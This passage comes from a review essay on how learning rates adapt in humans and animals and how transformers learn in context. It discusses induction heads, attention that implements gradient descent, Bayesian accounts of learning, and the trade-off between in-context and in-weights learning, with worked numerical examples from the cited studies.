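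In people, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, separated learning rates that people adjust on the spot from those they remember from earlier visits to the same place. Participants fished for crabs at six locations around an island. On each visit, the crabs had a hidden centre, and each sighting landed some distance from it. The best learning rate after the first sighting is:

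variance of the hidden centre / (variance of the hidden centre + variance of the sightings around it)

If the centre varies widely and sightings are precise, with variances of 9 and 1, a participant should move the cage 90% of the way to the first sighting, but only 10% if the variances are swapped. The two variances added up to the same total everywhere, so participants could not tell from the first sighting which kind of location it was. Any difference in how far they then moved the cage had to come from earlier visits.

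The 50 participants moved further after the first sighting at the precise locations than at the noisy ones. Another 53 people did the same in a brain scanner, and this difference grew as they gained experience. Activity patterns in their central orbitofrontal cortex also came to reflect the learning rate that suited each location, and these patterns appeared as soon as people saw where they were going to fish. Simoens and colleagues acknowledge that such scans cannot show whether the learning happens through activity or plasticity.

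### Bayesian inference over hidden states

Fast reversal learning may not require learning new values at all. An animal might know that the world has two possible states and only work out which one it is in. Suppose that either the left option pays 80% of the time and the right 20%, or the other way round. An animal is 95% sure that left is better, which is odds of 19 to 1. Each failure on the left is four times as likely if right is the better option, so three failures multiply the odds by 1/64:

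19 × 1/64 = 0.30, or a 23% chance that left is still better

The animal should now switch, but with a learning rate of 0.1, simple reward learning would only lower its estimate for the left option from 0.80 to 0.58, still far above the 0.20 it expects on the right.

The Bayesian account overlaps with meta-RL. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a formal connection between them, since training over many tasks gives a network something like a prior over tasks. Bayesian inference can describe what the animal computes, and meta-RL is a proposal about how the brain came to compute it. The activity of either kind of learner could reflect the probability that a reversal has happened. Kim, Chow and Averbeck, in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, examine how the prefrontal cortex represents this probability and compare it with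 trained recurrent networks.

People do not seem to carry out the ideal calculation exactly. In the crab task, the learning rate of an ideal learner would keep falling towards zero during a visit, but participants' rates levelled off at about 0.3. A model that adjusted the learning rate in response to recent errors fitted their choices better than the ideal model did. This is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but people could still be approximating it, with or without meta-RL.

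The accounts differ more clearly about what the brain stores in its connections and what it stores in its activity. Both mouse experiments used the same two options throughout. A practised mouse could therefore keep two sets of values in its connections, one for each state of the world, and use activity only to track which set applies. Blocking plasticity would then not impair the mouse's performance, even if activity could not hold a newly learned value.

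Harlow's procedure suggests a better test because it introduces new objects in every problem. Experimenters could train mice on many pairs of unfamiliar odours, then block plasticity while the mice learn another new pair. The mice should still learn quickly if neural activity can hold new associations, but fail if it only selects among stored values. The block would have to cover every region and type of plasticity that might contribute, which is difficult.

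Monkeys trained this way remembered individual solutions far better than the practised mice did, so activity may have guided the monkeys' next choice while plasticity made a lasting record, either at the same time or through later consolidation.

### Several learning systems side by side

Another long-standing view is that the brain has separate systems for reward learning. In one, dopamine strengthens actions that led to reward, and in the other, the prefrontal cortex plans with a model of the task. Researchers often tell the two apart with a two-step task in which choosing A usually leads to room 1 and choosing B to room 2. Suppose A unexpectedly leads to room 2, which gives a reward. Simple reinforcement favours choosing A again, but a planner chooses B, because B is the more reliable way to reach room 2.

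Wang and colleagues' network behaved like a planner, although its training algorithm had no model of the task. This shows that planning can arise without a separately built system. But the network showed only planning, whereas people in an earlier brain-imaging study showed a mixture of planning and simple reinforcement. Separate systems explain that mixture naturally. Meta-RL can accommodate it if dopamine also continues to change behaviour directly. Wang and colleagues leave open how to interpret the evidence for two systems.

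Dopamine experiments are also hard to interpret because dopamine may both change neural connections and carry information about reward. When rats choose between two levers, blocking dopamine after rewards from one lever makes them choose that lever less. The usual explanation is that their connections have changed, but Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network with frozen weights by feeding it the altered dopamine signal as information about reward.

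Disrupting dopamine bursts while an animal is first learning the two-step task could help distinguish the accounts. If dopamine trains the prefrontal planner, the disruption should impair later planning, even after dopamine has returned to normal. If the planner learns independently of dopamine, it should develop anyway.

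## How transformers learn from their context

A transformer with frozen weights can improve at a task within a single prompt, much as the recurrent networks in the meta-RL experiments improved within an episode. Training may have given it a procedure for learning from examples, or it may already have the needed skill and use the examples only to select it. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by examining what the network computes.

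How a transformer learns from its context depends partly on its training. In some experiments, researchers train transformers on a family of tasks they have defined, such as regression problems or mazes. A language model trains on text, so its task distribution is implicit in what people have written, and nobody can specify it exactly.

### Attention and induction heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's activations by fixed weight matrices to produce three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head scores each token up to that point by multiplying the entries of its key by the matching entries of the current token's query and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those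 proportions and adds the result to the current token's activations. After attention, a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

An induction head uses attention to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, for example, it predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two heads do this together in a two-layer model:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The activations at C now also record that B came before.
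2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches any key that records a preceding B. The key at C does, so the head copies C into the prediction.

The circuit matches tokens regardless of their meaning, so it can also continue sequences that never appeared in training. It is a very simple learning procedure, which predicts that whatever followed a token before will follow it again.

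In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in transformers. They found that the heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites later support from Crosbie and Shutova, who found that disabling the strongest induction heads in language models significantly reduced performance on both language tasks and abstract patterns.

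*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) supports the narrower claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning but other parts of the network matter too. All eight small language models in the study had strong induction heads, and disabling the strongest one impaired in-context copying. But disabling the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score changed by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

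### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Copying does not explain how a transformer could learn a numerical rule and apply it to a new number. Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of numbers, x and y, that follow the rule y = wx. The value of w differs between prompts, and the task is to predict y for a new x. An ordinary program could start from w = 0 and use gradient descent to reduce this loss:

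loss = sum over examples of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2N

With a learning rate of η, the first step changes w from 0 to:

w = (η/N) × sum over examples of yᵢ·xᵢ

Multiplying by the new x gives the prediction:

prediction = sum over examples of (η/N)·yᵢ × (xᵢ·x)

Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, computes:

output = sum over examples of valueᵢ × (keyᵢ·query)

The two formulas match if each example's key is xᵢ, its value is (η/N)·yᵢ, and the query is the new x. Fixed weight matrices can produce these if each token holds both the x and the y of one example. The key and query matrices pick out x, while the value matrix picks out y and a final scaling supplies η/N. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version that allows several inputs and outputs and any starting value of w.

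For example, take the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow y = 3x, and a new input of 4. The right answer is 12. With η = 0.2, η/N is 0.1, and the two calculations are:

gradient descent: w = 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 1.5 × 4 = 6

attention: 0.1×3×(1×4) + 0.1×6×(2×4) = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6

One step moves the prediction halfway to 12. The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new w's prediction from each y, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 6 becomes 3. A second layer with the same weights then adds 3 to the prediction, bringing it to 9, exactly what a second step of gradient descent would give. The transformer's own weights never change.

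This shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and after a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction. Both methods did worse on inputs larger than those in training, because the learning rate was then too high. The outer loop had fixed it for one range of inputs, much as it fixed a and b for one coin factory.

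Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that sped up learning. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair together in its first layer, then take one gradient step in its second. The copying resembles what a previous-token head does. Networks that used softmax throughout, as standard transformers do, matched gradient descent less closely.

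### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a more general connection between context and weight changes. The MLP in a transformer layer begins by multiplying the output of attention by a weight matrix W. Suppose that this output is a without the context and a + d with it. A changed matrix applied to a alone gives the same result:

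W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

With single numbers in place of lists, let W = 2, a = 3 and d = 1.5. The left side is 2 × (3 + 1.5) = 9. On the right, ΔW is 1, so the result is (2 + 1) × 3 = 9. The context therefore has the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights, although the weights stay the same.

The equation holds for any prompt, including nonsense, and even for a network with random weights, so it does not by itself show that the network is learning. Dherin and colleagues also describe the implied weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of changes fits that description if one chooses a suitable loss.

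The experiments by Dherin and colleagues are better evidence. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as real gradient steps on the same examples and reduced the error in a similar way. The implied change differs for each token, so in general no single weight change can exactly replace a prompt. For regression, the researchers could approximate one by fitting it to many queries at once.

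### The Bayesian account

In-context learning can also be understood by looking at which forecasts are rewarded during training. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a network trained to predict across many tasks should come to approximate Bayesian inference, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

Suppose a factory makes coins with every bias equally likely. Of 1,200 coins, about 400 land heads on their first two flips, and about 300 of those land heads on the third flip too. The network isn't given any coin's bias, so it has to make the same forecast whenever the first two flips are heads. The forecast with the lowest average loss is the actual frequency, 300/400, or 0.75. The Bayesian formula for this factory, with a = b = 1, gives the same answer: (2 + 1)/(2 + 2).

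The same reasoning applies to every possible sequence of flips. In general, the best forecast is:

chance of next outcome = sum over tasks of P(task given the data so far) × P(outcome given the task)

This is the posterior prediction. A flexible enough network will approximate it if training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

Ortega and colleagues examined the memory states of a small LSTM trained on sequences of ten coin flips. The states formed a grid arranged by the number of heads and tails so far, and a head followed by a tail led to nearly the same state as a tail followed by a head. The network had learned to keep the two counts that the ideal forecast needs and largely ignore the order. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar match between trained and ideal agents on other prediction tasks and on slot-machine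 games.

Gradient descent is one way of computing such forecasts, so both accounts can be right about the same network. The mechanism may depend on the network's size. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) cites work in which small transformers trained on regression behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones came closer to the Bayesian ideal.

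### In-context reinforcement learning in mazes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied the procedure a transformer learns for a harder problem, finding a reward in an unfamiliar maze. In each training task, a three-layer transformer received a record of an agent exploring a maze. Each entry gave a location, a move, the next location and any reward. The transformer then received a current location, and training adjusted its weights to make it better at predicting the best move from there. Fang and Rajan then froze the weights and tested the transformer on new mazes, whose locations had unfamiliar sensory descriptions.

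In a five-by-five grid, the transformer performed close to its best when the record contained a single reward. If the record showed only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did much worse with the same records, as expected, since it had no earlier experience of such mazes.

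Researchers call learning from reward estimates alone model-free, and planning with a model of the task model-based. The transformer did not fit either description:

- **Model-free learning.** In tree-shaped mazes with 127 locations, Fang and Rajan could read reliable estimates of future reward from the activations only within two or three steps of the goal. That is too short a range to guide a longer journey.
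- **Model-based planning.** A planner needs information about the steps between its current location and the goal. When Fang and Rajan blocked attention to those steps at the moment of decision, the transformer could still choose correctly.

In the grid, the transformer seems to have used the record to work out approximate coordinates for each location. It then calculated the direction of the reward and moved that way. In the trees, it marked the entries in the record that lay on the path between the root and the reward. If the current location appeared in a marked entry, the transformer used that entry to choose a branch. Otherwise, it moved back towards the root. Moving back is a good default because only 6 of the 127 locations require a left or right branch.

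Much of the computation therefore took place while the transformer processed the record, and its activations stored the results for later use. The transformer learned by using a procedure it had acquired, but that procedure depends heavily on the task distribution. For example, moving back towards the root of a tree makes no sense in a grid, which has no root.

The result also shows that behaviour alone may not reveal which procedure a network uses. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network chose as a planner would in the two-step task, but a network can do that without working through a route when it decides. Fang and Rajan's description of the strategies is still partly a hypothesis, because it relies on what they could decode from the activations and on tests that blocked attention.

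### From trained tasks to language models

Shen and colleagues object that such experiments show only what transformers can do when trained directly on a family of tasks. The regression models are trained on long lists of examples from the same kind of problem they are later tested on. Language models are trained on ordinary text, which rarely has that structure and may produce a different procedure.

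Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order. But when the researchers put eight examples of news classification in the prompt in ten different orders, the model's predictions varied, and they varied more than those from order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. The model's output probabilities with examples in its prompt also differed clearly from those after gradient descent on the same examples.

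These results are strong evidence against an exact equivalence, but a language model could still use something like gradient descent as part of a more complicated process. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network where this might happen, and they treat the question as open.

Another of their arguments is weaker. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices are not nearly that sparse. However, von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices could look quite different.

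The Bayesian account extends more easily to text. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept behind a document because the concept helps predict the rest of the text. Examples in a prompt then act as evidence about the concept they share. Ortega and colleagues describe how training on a single stream of data, without separate tasks, could also produce this kind of inference. A predictor with limited memory keeps returning to the same internal state while the world is in different states, and each return works like the start of a new task. Engineers can't easily control what procedure the predictor learns this way.

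Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how open language models predict coin flips. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Those not further trained to follow instructions generally gave heads a probability of 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the forecasts, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

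When the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence, the models' forecasts followed. Simple Bayesian counting adapted too slowly to match them, but a version that gradually discounts old flips fitted much better:

heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the latest flip is heads

The tails count works the same way. If γ were 0.9, a flip from ten flips ago would count about a third as much as the latest one. Like a high learning rate, discounting works best when conditions change. It may therefore suit ordinary text, where the subject often changes, but the experiment does not test whether this is why the models discount. The models appear to use a roughly Bayesian procedure with assumptions that come from text rather than from coins.

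### Learning a task or selecting one

Even if a language model uses the examples in a prompt as evidence, it might only be identifying a task it learned in pretraining. Researchers call this task retrieval, as opposed to task learning, in which the model learns a relationship that is new to it.

The coin factories show that the two can be hard to separate. If the factory makes only coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the learner has to select one of two known possibilities. If every bias is possible, it has to estimate a number it may never have seen before, but it can use Bayes' rule in both cases.

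It also sets a limit, since no evidence can raise the probability of a task if that probability starts at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot make an ideal Bayesian predictor perform well on a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in its training distribution. For the most advanced models, however, it is hard to say which tasks are that new.

#### Random and reversed labels

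In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models prompts containing examples with randomly chosen labels, so a positive film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". Accuracy on new inputs barely fell across a range of tasks. If the models had been learning the link between inputs and labels from the prompt, random labels should have ruined their performance. The examples seemed mainly to show the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, which was enough for the models to select a skill they already had.

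Research on function vectors suggests how such a selection could work. In 2023, two groups found that the examples in a prompt can produce a compact pattern of activations that represents the task. Adding this pattern to the activations for a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that write the pattern from those that cancel it, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examines how each example contributes to it.

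In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Small models mostly kept using the labels in their usual sense, but the largest models followed the reversed ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, because only the reversed labels give models an alternative rule to learn.

The Bayesian account allows either response, depending on how strong the model's prior is. In a simple model in *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), three reversed examples are enough to nearly swap the probabilities of two labels. Suppose a learner starts 90% sure that a positive review gets the label "positive". If this prior counts for as much as one example, three reversed examples lower the probability to 0.9/4, or 23%. If it counts for as much as 40 examples, the probability falls only to 36/43, or 84%. The calculation does not explain why larger models switch more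 readily.

#### Substituting the words

Following reversed labels still requires little learning, since the model can already judge reviews and only has to swap the labels. Jane Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, but a model could still recognise the task from the readable reviews. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed the inputs.

In one condition, a fixed code replaced many of the words, so that "love" might become "today" every time it appeared. In the other, each appearance got a new random replacement. Both conditions disrupt the text, but only the fixed code contains a pattern that a model can learn from the prompt.

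With 20 examples, four open language models from 2024 did better with the fixed code than with random replacements in 13 of 16 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, where guessing would give 50%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65% with random replacements and 72% with the fixed code. With 50 examples, the scores rose to 73% and 83%.

A model might decode "today" back into "love", or learn that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews. Either way, it has learned something it could not have learned in pretraining. But even with random replacements, the model scored well above chance, probably because the unchanged words still helped it recognise the task. In these tests on Amazon reviews, the fixed code accounted for less than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

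Fang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights instead of 8 billion. The larger model was more accurate in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions was no wider.

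## When training favours learning in context over storing answers in weights

A transformer can store an answer in its weights or work it out from the prompt, and on many training examples both methods lead to the same prediction. The loss measures only the prediction, so it does not directly favour either. To find out what leads a model to use one method over the other, researchers have trained small transformers on data whose statistics they controlled.

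### Bursts and rare items

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed eight labelled characters, then a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could instead find a match and copy its label.

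One test used new characters with random labels, so the transformer could label them correctly only by learning from the sequence. Another used familiar characters with no match in the sequence, so the transformer had to rely on knowledge stored in its weights.

As the share of bursty sequences rose, the transformers learned more in context and memorised less. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also increased when a character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence, and when the drawings of each character varied more. Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may appear in very few documents but many times in each, and "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout a document.

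The type of network mattered too. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the in-context test. Recurrent networks did learn in their activations in the slot-machine experiments, where the payouts changed in every episode, so memorising them was useless.

In most of these experiments, transformers that did well on one test did badly on the other, whereas large language models clearly have both abilities. Chan and colleagues obtained both by making some characters much more common than others, following Zipf's law:

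frequency of the kth most common item ∝ 1/k^α

For this experiment, the researchers rotated and flipped the drawings to make 12,800 characters. When α is 0, all characters are equally common. When α is 1, the most common character accounts for about 10% of appearances and the top ten for about 29%, while most of the others are very rare. This is close to the distribution of words in natural languages. At this setting, the transformers memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones in context. Steeper distributions weakened in-context learning.

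### In-context learning can fade

Those experiments ended after 500,000 training steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports training runs of up to 50 million steps. In-context learning rose to a peak and then gradually disappeared, although every training sequence contained a matching example the model could copy from. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. The same thing happened in transformers of different depths, and when token representations from a language model replaced the images.

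A possible cause is that softmax attention never focuses entirely on the matching example. If the match scores 3 points higher than each of seven other examples, it gets 74% of the attention, and at 6 points higher it gets 98%. The rest goes to examples that may have the wrong label. An answer stored in the weights avoids this error, so memorising could keep a small advantage over learning in context even when both are almost always right.

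In-context learning faded more slowly with more characters, moderately skewed frequencies or wider networks. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevented fading for as long as the researchers trained the transformers, but those transformers memorised little. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in text may explain why nobody had yet reported fading in these models.

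### Competition and cooperation between circuits

It is puzzling that in-context learning appears at all if another method eventually replaces it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in a two-layer transformer that received only two labelled characters before each query.

The method that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The transformer had stored which label belonged to each character, but it could use these pairings only when the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence, even if it was beside the wrong character. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence, the transformer followed the swap early in training but later gave the labels it had memorised.

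Both methods used almost the same second layer, which copied a label from the sequence into the prediction. The heads in the first layer initially passed information about each character to the label after it, as in the first step of an induction head, but later made each position attend mainly to itself. The two methods therefore competed for the first layer.

This sharing helped in-context learning form. When the character labels changed with every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a new transformer learned very slowly. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a transformer that had ended up with the hybrid method. But if a transformer had fully developed the hybrid method first, in-context learning never appeared.

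The researchers used this account to find a way to keep in-context learning from fading. In their original data, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character. When they used the identical image instead, copying from the context became as accurate as the hybrid method, and in-context learning formed sooner and persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

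### A race between memorising and learning in context

As the number of items in the training data grows, transformers can switch abruptly from memorising to learning in context. This could be because they run out of room to memorise. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested this explanation using a model with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each sequence contained 100 labelled items, one of which matched the query.

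The network memorised when the training data had far fewer than 10,000 items and learned in context when it had far more. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and few runs ended up in between. The MLP could memorise as many as 50,000 items if it trained for long enough, so limited capacity did not explain the switch to in-context learning.

What mattered was speed. Memorising K items took a time proportional to K^0.7. The time needed to acquire in-context learning did not depend on K, but it grew in proportion to N, the number of labelled items in a sequence. If the MLP finished memorising first, it left almost no error for gradient descent to correct, so in-context learning never developed. The switch should therefore happen where the two times are equal:

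K^0.7 ∝ N, so K ∝ N^1.43

Doubling the sequence length should raise the threshold about 2.7 times. Nguyen and Reddy varied the length and measured an exponent of 1.41, very close to the prediction.

They attribute fading to memorisation, which continues slowly after in-context learning has developed. As the stored answers improve, in-context learning does less to reduce the loss, and a penalty on large attention weights can erode it. But in their model it fades only with such a penalty. In the 2023 experiments it faded without one, which competition for shared circuits explains better.

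Capacity may still matter in other networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds, the first of which depends on learning speed. According to the paper, this is why the switch looks like a race in some settings and a shortage of capacity in others.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same changes without looking at circuits, by comparing transformers with two ideal Bayesian forecasters. The memorising forecaster bases its predictions only on the tasks used in training, while the generalising forecaster bases them on the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn.

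Suppose a factory makes coins of every bias equally often, but training uses only three of them, with biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After many flips of a new coin with a bias of 0.7, the generalising forecaster gives heads a probability of about 0.7. The memorising forecaster settles on 0.5, because the 0.5 coin fits the flips best of the three training coins.

On the training coins themselves, the memorising forecaster does better. Even so, transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks often resemble the generalising forecaster first and the memorising one later. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions, since a long list of known tasks is complex. Roughly speaking, memorising takes over when:

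amount of training × reduction in loss from memorising > extra complexity of memorising

With enough training, the total benefit of memorising the tasks outweighs the extra complexity of storing them, and the model switches from learning in context to memorising. Adding tasks delays the switch because the list becomes more complex and memorising it brings less benefit, as the known tasks cover more of the possible range. If doubling the number of tasks doubled the extra complexity and halved the benefit, the switch would need four times as much training. In the experiments, the time to switch did rise faster than the number of tasks.

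With three fitted parameters, the theory closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training on three kinds of problem. This doesn't show that a transformer calculates the trade-off, because the same pattern could arise if complex solutions simply take longer to learn, as they tend to. Two predictors may also not always be enough, since *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes four competing procedures in its transformers.

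### A test of the evolutionary prediction

Ku and colleagues tested whether transformers follow the biological pattern in which stable environments favour fixed traits and changing environments with reliable cues favour flexible ones. They compare knowledge in the weights to genetically fixed traits, and in-context learning to phenotypic plasticity.

They varied two properties of the training data. Environmental stability is how consistent the right answers are from one training batch to the next, and cue reliability is how accurately the examples in a prompt reflect the current answers. All the sequences in a batch came from the same environment, much as animals of one generation face the same conditions.

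| | Wave task | Character task |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The height and phase of a sine wave | A label of 0 or 1 for each of 1,623 Omniglot characters |
| Prompt | Ten points near the wave, then a new position | Two labelled characters, then another drawing of one of them |
| More stability | The wave changes less between batches | Each label is more likely to stay the same |
| More reliable cues | The points have less random noise | The labels in the prompt are more often right |

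A number α between 0 and 1 sets the stability. In the wave task, it controls how much of the old wave carries over:

new settings = α × old settings + (1 − α) × random settings

In the character task, each label stays the same from one batch to the next with probability (1 + α)/2. When α is 0.8, for example, 90% of labels stay the same. When α is 0, half of them change, so the old labels don't help predict the new ones.

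Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers at 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of cue reliability in each task, for a total of 264 settings. They also varied the number of characters in another nine settings. They trained each of the 273 settings with three random seeds, for 819 runs in all.

To find out what a transformer relied on, they gave it an accurate prompt from a new environment whose answers conflicted with those of the current training environment. They then calculated a preference score:

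preference for context = error against the training answer / (error against the training answer + error against the prompt's answer)

If a prediction has an error of 0.9 against the training answer and 0.1 against the prompt's answer, the score is 0.9. The score is 1 if the transformer relies entirely on context and 0 if it relies entirely on weights. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because a transformer that had learned neither set of answers would also score about 0.5.

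The results mostly matched the biological prediction. In the wave task, models relied less on context as the environment became more stable, with a sharp drop near complete stability. At that point they relied mainly on their weights, however accurate the examples were. In less stable environments, they relied more on context when the examples were more accurate.

In the character task, cue reliability mattered most until α reached about 0.95. Beyond that, reliance on context generally fell steeply. Even at an α of 0.95, a character's label had a 24% chance of being different the next time it was queried, because each batch had only 128 queries for 1,623 characters and a given character was the query about once every 13 batches. As in the biological theory, the rate of change matters relative to the time available for learning.

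### Why the order of learning varies

Transformers sometimes changed methods during training. In the character task with a completely stable environment, they typically relied on context first and on weights later, a change that Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. In the wave task with α at 0.8, transformers relied more on weights at first and then moved towards context, especially when the examples were accurate.

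The proposed explanation is that transformers first acquire whichever method is easier to learn. A single wave is easy to store, but working out an unfamiliar wave from ten points requires something like regression. With characters, finding a match is easy, while memorising 1,623 labels is slow.

Ku and colleagues measured the total loss of in-context and in-weights learning over a whole training run, each in an environment that strongly favoured it. The environment for in-context learning was completely unstable with perfect cues, while the one for in-weights learning was completely stable with very unreliable cues. In-context learning had the lower total loss on the character task, and in-weights learning had the lower total on the wave task.

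This measure nearly restates how fast each method is learned, so a stronger test is to change how much training memorisation requires. Every character comes up at least once after about 13,000 random queries when there are 1,623 characters, and after about 520 when there are 100. The researchers made this change in a nearly stable environment (α = 0.999) where 95% of the labels in prompts were right. With 1,623 characters, transformers relied on context from early on and continued to do so, but reducing the number to 100 made them rely on weights at first and switch to context later.

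The later switch to context is harder to explain. With only 100 characters, remembering each character's most recent label would be right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for using the label in the prompt. However, gradient descent replaces old labels gradually, and its steps became smaller as training went on, so the weights may have been slow to learn the few labels that changed.

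### Where the parallel with evolution breaks down

When cues were perfect, transformers in the character task kept relying on context even in a completely stable environment. Biologists would usually expect flexibility to disappear there, because maintaining it lowers fitness, as it did in the fruit flies bred to learn better. A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not its prompt is useful, so maintaining in-context learning may have very little downside.

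Another possibility is that memorising the labels was too slow for the 50,000 training steps that Ku and colleagues used. In-context learning faded in the 2023 experiments, which also had fixed labels and reliable examples, but only after far more training. The 2025 experiments suggest that maintaining in-context learning can also have a drawback, because it occupies attention heads that another method could use.

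Ku and colleagues claim only a similarity of function, not of mechanism. They leave open whether transformers have a counterpart to the Baldwin effect, in which early in-context learning would speed up later storage in the weights. In the experiments on shared circuits, the slowly developing hybrid method instead helped in-context learning.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to large language models, because small networks remain common in this research. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), for example, studies both kinds of learning in a transformer with about 50,000 weights, which trains in under a minute.

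Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used more realistic conditions in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. They fine-tuned a full language model on different collections of prompts and produced similar in-context and in-weights behaviour. But a pretrained language model can already learn in context, so this experiment cannot show how the ability arose in pretraining.

### People and transformers with the same training distributions

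In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) compared small transformers with 530 people. On each trial, participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. The ring included a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was always three places clockwise from that copy. Participants received feedback after each answer, so they could either discover the rule or memorise the digit for each picture.

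In the first experiment, the researchers used Zipf's law to control how often pictures repeated over 150 training trials. Every central picture was different when the exponent α was 0, while one picture appeared 139 times when α was 4. Afterwards, the researchers used new pictures to test whether participants had learned the rule, and old pictures without a match in the ring to test their memory. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

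| Training | People: rule | People: memory | Transformers: rule | Transformers: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures different (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | Nearly 100% | Chance |
| One picture dominates (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

For both people and transformers, the change from learning the rule to memorising happened at around α = 1, where Chan and colleagues had found transformers that could do both. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield argue that averaging across networks can be misleading, because at α = 1 some of their transformers learned the rule and others memorised, but none did both well. Larger versions, with up to ten layers, gave the same result. The two teams used different tasks, so it remains unclear whether Chan and colleagues' transformers were also split between learning the rule and memorising.

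Another mixture of pictures worked better. Half the central pictures came from the varied distribution and half from a repetitive one with α = 2. With this training, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests.

The similar results do not mean that people and transformers learn in the same way. The people had a lifetime of experience at finding patterns and were told that a rule determined the right answer. The transformers started from random weights and trained on 640,000 sequences.

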